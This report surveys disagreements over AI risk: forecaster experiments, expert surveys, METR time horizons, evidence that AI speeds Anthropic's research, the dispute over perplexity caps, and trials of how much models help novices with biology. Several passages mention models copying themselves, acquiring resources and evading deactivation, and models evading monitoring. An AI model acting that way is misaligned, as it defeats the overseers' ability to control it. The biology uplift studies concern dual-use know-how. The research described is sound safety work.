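A second score measured how much a crux was expected to narrow the gap between two people. The researchers calculated it for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a worried participant. The highest-scoring question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The pair with the median score on this question was "Blake", a sceptic, and "Yael", a worried participant (both aliases).

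| | Chance of such a finding | Catastrophe: estimate now | If testers find these abilities | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

The researchers combined Blake's and Yael's forecasts of the finding into one probability, 22.17%, and used it to weight the two outcomes. Using the logarithmic scale, they calculated that learning the answer would shrink the disagreement by an expected 5.35%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. Averaging the two gaps in ordinary percentage points with the same weights gives about 21.7, an expected reduction of about 1.0 point rather than 1.2.

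Even that gain depends on whose forecast of the test is right. Blake expects the answer to lower Yael's risk estimate, but Yael doesn't. On average, the gap between them will shrink by almost two points if Blake's 15% is correct and stay the same if Yael's 31.5% is correct.

Yael's and Blake's estimates would move closer together only if testers found nothing. A positive finding would raise Yael's estimate much more than Blake's, widening the gap in percentage points. The median sceptic would have reacted more strongly than Blake, raising the estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

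### Why a single answer would not do more

The two groups considered different evidence important. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution in principle, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics were more interested in whether new technology could kill everyone, and in whether AI would interfere in an election or seek power so plainly that its developers shut it down.

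The most informative question for each group that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would revise their estimates if the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI rose to at least 5%. Worried participants would revise theirs if three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of an existential catastrophe. Most sceptics would ignore those researchers, so the question would leave the median pair about 10% further apart. One sceptic saw little reason to follow the researchers when they changed their minds if their arguments were unconvincing now.

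Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. They included whether American economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the US government would require tests before AI systems are deployed.

The 5% figure applies to one question at a time. Several surprising answers together might move people much further, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about this. They may also have missed better questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a companion project, tested another way to find such questions by asking experts to build small networks of linked forecasting questions.

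### The next thousand years

The groups were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider range of harms from AI over a longer period: extinction, a 50% fall in the world's population, or average human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

| Period | Sceptical median | Worried median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

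Much of the convergence came from the wider definition of harm. For the period before 2100, the worried group's median was only about five times the sceptics' on this question, compared with 250 times on existential catastrophe. The longer period brought the totals closer because sceptics expected most of the danger after 2100. Medians from separate questions need not add up to the total.

Both groups expected AI to become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics explained that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose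 not to deploy what they had built.

Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Worried participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and thought that humanity might fare as badly once AI was much more capable. They were also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. These habits of thought work like priors, and a test of one AI model does little to change them.

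### What later events did to the forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
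| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results support the experts' picture of near-term AI progress. However, the four questions are closely related, so the results are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

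The institute found almost no correlation between how well people forecast the 38 questions and how much long-term risk they saw, so accuracy did not show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. The institute scored old forecasts and reported no new ones for 2100, so its results do not establish whether anyone changed their long-term view. A superforecaster surprised by the Olympiad result could have concluded that dangerous AI would arrive sooner, or only that AI was better at mathematics than expected.

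### Facts, mechanisms and values in a public debate

The adversarial collaboration asked people for probabilities, so it was better at finding differences in expectations than differences in values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looked for both in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. It used language models to break guests' opinions about AI into premises, including unstated ones. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments and looked for the root disagreements, which would remain even if the others were settled. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for 30 speakers.

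| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes: what leads to what | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% |

Claims about current facts made up 38.6% of the premises in the arguments about existential risk, but only half that share of the disagreements. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Agreeing on what today's models can do would not settle either question, though experiments might help with the causal parts of each.

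*Why They Disagree* has a separate category for forecasts, which an earlier version lacked. The change matters because researchers can check a claim about a current model now but may have to wait decades to check a forecast.

Koçak and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say the adversarial collaboration independently found that conflicts of values were not the cause of the disagreement. A study of probabilities could easily miss such conflicts. The podcast analysis is better evidence on this point, but guests may present their views differently to an audience than in a company's decision meeting.

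### Two surveys of experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and identified two clusters of belief. Respondents in one cluster saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while those in the other saw it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. Only 21% of all respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research.

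The correlation was weak (−0.23), however, and causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field also had participants read one of four short passages, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article, and their opinions barely changed. With 87 people spread over four passages, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect, but the longer experiment with forecasters also gives little reason to think that reading would remove the disagreement.

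*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks. Assuming no new safeguards, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the risks. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5%, or 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or comparable damage to institutions, which is a far lower threshold than existential catastrophe.

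The Delphi study asked experts about the probability of harm separately from responsibility for preventing it. This roughly divides empirical questions from normative ones, which concern what people ought to do. The division is incomplete because the definition of responsibility included an actor's ability to address a risk and its part in causing it, as well as its obligation to address it. For most risks, the experts agreed that developers of general-purpose AI were highly responsible, but they agreed less about what to worry about most. When each chose three main concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

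### From forecasters to companies

None of the 22 forecasters had a product to defend, and the institute paid them by the hour whatever they concluded, yet their views barely changed. Disagreement about AI risk can therefore last without commercial interests, and an executive who holds the same view after a long debate is not necessarily acting in bad faith. The experiment does not show how much harder it would have been to change the forecasters' minds if billions of dollars had depended on their answers.

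The evidence available in 2023 was also thin. Participants had few test results to examine and mainly exchanged arguments and forecasts, so the experiment shows more about the effects of discussion than about those of shared evidence. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory would, but they were predicting their own reactions, in some cases after ten minutes' thought. A sceptic who expected a test result to raise their estimate tenfold might, when it arrived, decide that the AI had met the test's criteria only on a technicality.

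Companies might also need less agreement than the forecasters were looking for. One sceptic wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity, because both were "too damn high".

Companies could also use the scoring method to choose which tests to pay for. A test would not help settle their dispute if neither company expected any result to change its estimate of the danger. The forecasters' distrust of each other's authorities suggests that the companies should also agree on who will judge the result, because a verdict from one side's experts might drive them further apart.

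## How fast AI capabilities are advancing

The speed of AI progress is the most clearly factual of the developers' disputes. Forecasters had few test results to argue about in 2023, but there are now plenty.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, an early form of recursive self-improvement is already under way. Others accept that progress is fast but consider it ordinary and expect its effects to spread slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues for this view. It compares AI to electricity, which did little to raise factories' productivity for decades because owners first had to redesign the factories around it. Leaders of frontier developers rarely take this view. Even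 Zuckerberg, who opposes slowing down, thinks a company that neglects self-improvement will fall behind.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure is the time horizon from METR, the testing organisation whose verdict on self-copying AI was the top-scoring crux in the forecasters' experiment. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are hard to translate into practical ability.

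METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half.

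METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. It also does not mean that the model works for two hours.

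*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons, the length of tasks AI models can complete, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months. The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025.

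METR had to write harder tasks to get the new figure because its old set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The uncertainty was already large before that. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error that doubles the estimated length of every task also doubles every horizon, which leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that grew with task length would distort the growth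 rate. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and true growth would be faster than measured.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth in 2024, when horizons passed through the lower range, may have required little improvement in capability. This does not explain the growth in 2026, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time.

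Time horizons leave out most kinds of work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. They also need little background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire, not by someone who knows the project. For its November update, METR added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kapoor, one of the two advocates of the "normal technology" view, said he was not surprised.

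### One number from many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI takes a different approach with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

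expected score on the benchmark = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer then searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that models need not all take the same tests. Two models that share no benchmark can be compared through other models that took both sets of tests. For example, an old model that was never tested on the newest benchmarks can be compared with a new model that gets nearly everything right on the old ones.

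The size of a point on the index is arbitrary, because Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as degrees Celsius does, so nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether progress is exponential or slowing. For example, a time horizon that doubles every few months is an exponential curve when plotted in hours but a straight line when plotted in log-hours. Two companies can therefore disagree about whether progress is dramatic because they plot the same data on different scales.

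The index also leaves out whatever its benchmarks do not test. In November 2026, Epoch tested models on tasks from its own work, and two models that tie on the index scored 17 points apart. Models with equal index scores may therefore perform differently on a particular organisation's work.

### What the companies measure about themselves

Outsiders depend on AI companies' internal figures to tell whether AI is speeding up AI research, because neither time horizons nor the index can show this. Anthropic has published the most such figures. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of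 code and not its quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's best model as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so a change in how generously they rate would look like a change in how much of the work Claude leads.

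Even if AI does a large share of the work on a research project, the project may not go much faster. Suppose AI makes four-fifths of the work four times as fast but does not speed up the remaining fifth, such as choosing which experiments to run. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4 of the original time, so it goes 2.5 times as fast. If AI did its four-fifths instantly, the project would still go only five times as fast. The key question is therefore whether AI can take over the remaining fifth.

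Anthropic has some evidence that Claude can judge what to do next in research. The company found 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had gone badly, these figures do not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, although it also relies on Claude grading Claude. The AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff rejected are evidence against AI having good research judgement, and people graded those.

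### When programmers misjudged their own speed

A randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 gives a reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them (Becker, Rush et al., *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools. Otherwise, programmers might have saved AI for the easy tasks and made it look more helpful than it was.

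Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. With only 16 people, the size of the effect was uncertain (the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer), but even the lower end contradicted what the programmers believed.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers a follow-up with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The experiment was therefore missing the tasks on which AI helped most. As people come to depend on a tool, it gets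 harder to find anyone who will work without it for comparison.

The first trial is therefore too old to show whether AI speeds up programming in late 2026. Its evidence about self-assessment is less dated. The programmers were off by about 39 percentage points in judging work they had just finished, which is a good reason to discount the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff until someone checks it against output.

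### An outside team inside Anthropic

METR then tried such a check. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

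The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes internal benchmarks. Scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

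When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Amodei made a claim about the cause of the speed-up as well as its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. This is the best outside evidence for Amodei's view, but it is a judgement by a small team about a single company.

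Other developers cannot check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Rivals can accept METR's conclusion on trust, but they have little new evidence to examine if they doubt it.

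Anthropic and METR appeared to disagree about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, but they were looking at the same number and differed mostly over how to word it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. A confidential version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

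### The quarrel over perplexity

To agree on limits to how fast AI advances, developers need a common way to measure it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to p_N:

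log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss". Developers reduce it during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

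Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes from prediction and that later training only harnesses it. He also published figures that OpenAI had kept private. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and that no company cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. According to *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (InfoQ, 2026), one such milestone might be a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

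Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss was a poor basis for a limit. His main objection is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, reproduces his comparison of four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's index:

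| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Kaplan also objects that a company could shift its loss by changing its training data mix or the test format. He adds that a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

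OpenAI's own numbers support Kaplan's main point. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among models anyone can download, capability rose 52% as fast at equal perplexity as it did among the best models. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

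Perplexity still has an advantage over computing power, which several laws use to define a frontier model, because it reflects improvements in training efficiency that a count of operations leaves out. The count itself is also disputed. David Sacks, a former White House official responsible for AI, wrote in response to Amodei's November essay that frontier models now take about 10²⁷ operations to train. Days later, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶, and that public estimates were usually too high.

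Each company proposed a type of measure it already used, and that choice might benefit it. A cap on perplexity would favour whichever company gains most from reinforcement learning at a given loss. On Kaplan's figures that might be OpenAI, which gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while Anthropic gained 10 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with loss nearly unchanged in both cases. A cap on an index score would favour a company whose models are more useful than others with the same score. That would be Anthropic, if METR is right to suspect that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Both inferences are weak, because the loss figures cover only a handful of models and METR raised its explanation only as a possibility. Some evidence also suggests that the companies were not simply acting in their own interest. OpenAI's pretraining improved steeply in 2026,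 so a perplexity cap would restrain the company where it is now advancing fastest, and publishing the figures gave its competitors useful information.

For now, the two companies' curves are only partly shared evidence. Each company measures loss on its own private code, and models divide text into tokens differently, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their heights, and they cannot verify either curve. A third party could keep a body of text that no company has trained on and run every company's models on it. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would correct for the differences in how models divide text.

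### Where the curve goes next

The measurements have settled part of the dispute. Models have improved quickly on tasks with checkable answers, and faster since 2024 than before. It is no longer reasonable to claim that progress on these tasks has stalled, or that AI contributes little to building AI. It is less certain how much AI speeds up research as a whole, and the evidence about models' judgement is conflicting.

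These measures have also led forecasters to revise predictions they had made in advance. ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. They did not, and *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* revises the forecast towards slower progress. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

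Small differences about the growth rate lead to very different forecasts. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon will grow to about 2,700 hours in two years, which is more than a year of full-time work. If the doubling time returns to seven months, it will grow to about 290 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers an extreme case, which its author thought unlikely, where horizons double every month after the release of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. They would then have grown from 87 hours to more than 11,000 by the end of the year.

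Past data cannot show which of these rates will continue, because the rival theories all fit it. Anthropic itself describes a scenario in which progress levels off, either because more data and computing power do not produce good research judgement or because chips and electricity run short. It considers this unlikely, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Pachocki expects that AI could bring a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, similar to the recent one in mathematics. The comparison may not hold, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while a new training method may need a long and expensive experiment. Researchers could test it by measuring what share of a company's training improvements came from ideas that AI proposed, and whether that share was growing.

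Agreement about future capabilities would not settle the disagreement about danger. The sceptical and worried forecasters of 2023 largely agreed on how capable AI would become this century, but still gave very different probabilities of an existential catastrophe. The argument that AI's effects spread slowly applies better to some risks than to others. A hospital or a factory may need years to reorganise around AI, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day it finishes training. If a model makes criminals better at breaking into computer networks, they do not have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt it either.

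## How much models help attackers

Researchers have two ways to measure how much AI could help an attacker. They can give people a task, let some of them use a model, and compare the two groups' success. Or they can give the task to the model and see whether it succeeds alone. Most public evidence about biological weapons comes from comparing groups of people, and most evidence about cyberattacks comes from testing models alone. The cyber tests have given clearer answers so far, but this reflects differences in the tests as much as differences in the dangers.

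### Novices in a laboratory

In a randomised uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI models, then give both groups the same tasks. Both groups can use the internet, so the difference in their results measures how much the models add to ordinary searching.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this type in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Working with a harmless virus, they spent eight weeks attempting five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.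 The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The researchers' preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter, but also with models more than doubling it.

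Other measures suggested a benefit. In the model group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

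The trial was less informative than its size suggests because so few people succeeded. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the central tasks. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

By Bayes' theorem, such a result should only slightly weaken someone's belief that the models double a novice's odds. Suppose a biosecurity expert gives that claim a 70% probability, and gives 30% to the claim that the models make no difference. The trial had a 64% chance of missing a doubling, and about a 95% chance of finding no effect if there was none. The likelihood ratio is 64/95, or 0.67, which lowers the expert's 70% to 61%. The exact counts are somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling, because they slightly favoured the internet group. The trial also provides stronger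 evidence against larger effects. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, so an expert who gave that claim 70%, and no difference 30%, should drop to about 40%.

### Biology at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. In the study, 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of them, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each worked either only with models or only without them. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

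For four of the question sets, the researchers also had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so many novices were not making full use of the models.

Both studies used models of about the same generation, so their results probably differ because of the type of work they tested. The evidence suggests that, with the models of mid-2025, most novices who could plan an experiment would still have failed in the laboratory.

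The laboratory participants' opinions fit this explanation. Over the weeks, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models were helping. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and novices could not easily spot these errors.

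### Experts, newer models and rare successes

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. A trained biologist has the manual skill the novices lacked, can recognise a wrong answer and knows what to ask next. These advantages could make a model more useful to an expert than to a novice. But an expert also needs less help, so the uplift could be smaller. A trial with novices does not show which effect is stronger.

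The models have changed too. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last laboratory session, and they note that newer biology systems make fewer of the errors that held their participants back. AI agents can now complete far longer tasks than they could in mid-2025. A company that wants to test its latest model would need a new trial, and those results might also be out of date by the time the trial finished.

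Some features of the trial probably made the work easier than a real attack. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. The success rates in both groups may therefore overstate what a novice could do alone.

How much an uplift of 1.4 matters depends on how many people attempt an attack. If nobody does, the uplift causes no deaths. But suppose 100 people attempt a biological attack over ten years, and 1 in 100 would succeed without AI. If models multiplied each person's chance of success by 1.4, they would add 0.4 successful attacks on average, which is a lot if one attack could kill a million people.

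### Precautions before the results came in

Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their safeguards before anyone had run a large laboratory trial. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as meant to make a model harder to use for catastrophic harm and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed these protections, but its policy required them unless it could show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

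In Anthropic's own trials, the model gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire biological weapons, and this contributed to the decision, according to Zhang and colleagues. But uplift studies before theirs were very small, some with only 8 to 10 participants.

OpenAI took a similar view. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards and more outside testing. The following month, it gave a "High" rating to ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a web browser for its user. The company said the rating was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

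Three of their rivals reached more varied conclusions about models from the same year. Google DeepMind reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for weapons-related knowledge, which its policy sets below the threshold. The same month, xAI reported that Grok 4 outscored human experts on some biology tests, and it used filters to block requests about biological and chemical weapons. Meta had let anyone download Llama 4 in April, under a policy that rules out releasing models it considers high-risk. The companies used different tests and thresholds, so it is unclear from their decisions alone whether they disagreed about what the models could do or about how much danger justifies a precaution.

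The laboratory trial later gave the developers shared evidence, which they probably had as much reason to trust as any other biological result. It tested models from three competing developers, including Opus 4, and the researchers registered their main measure beforehand. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

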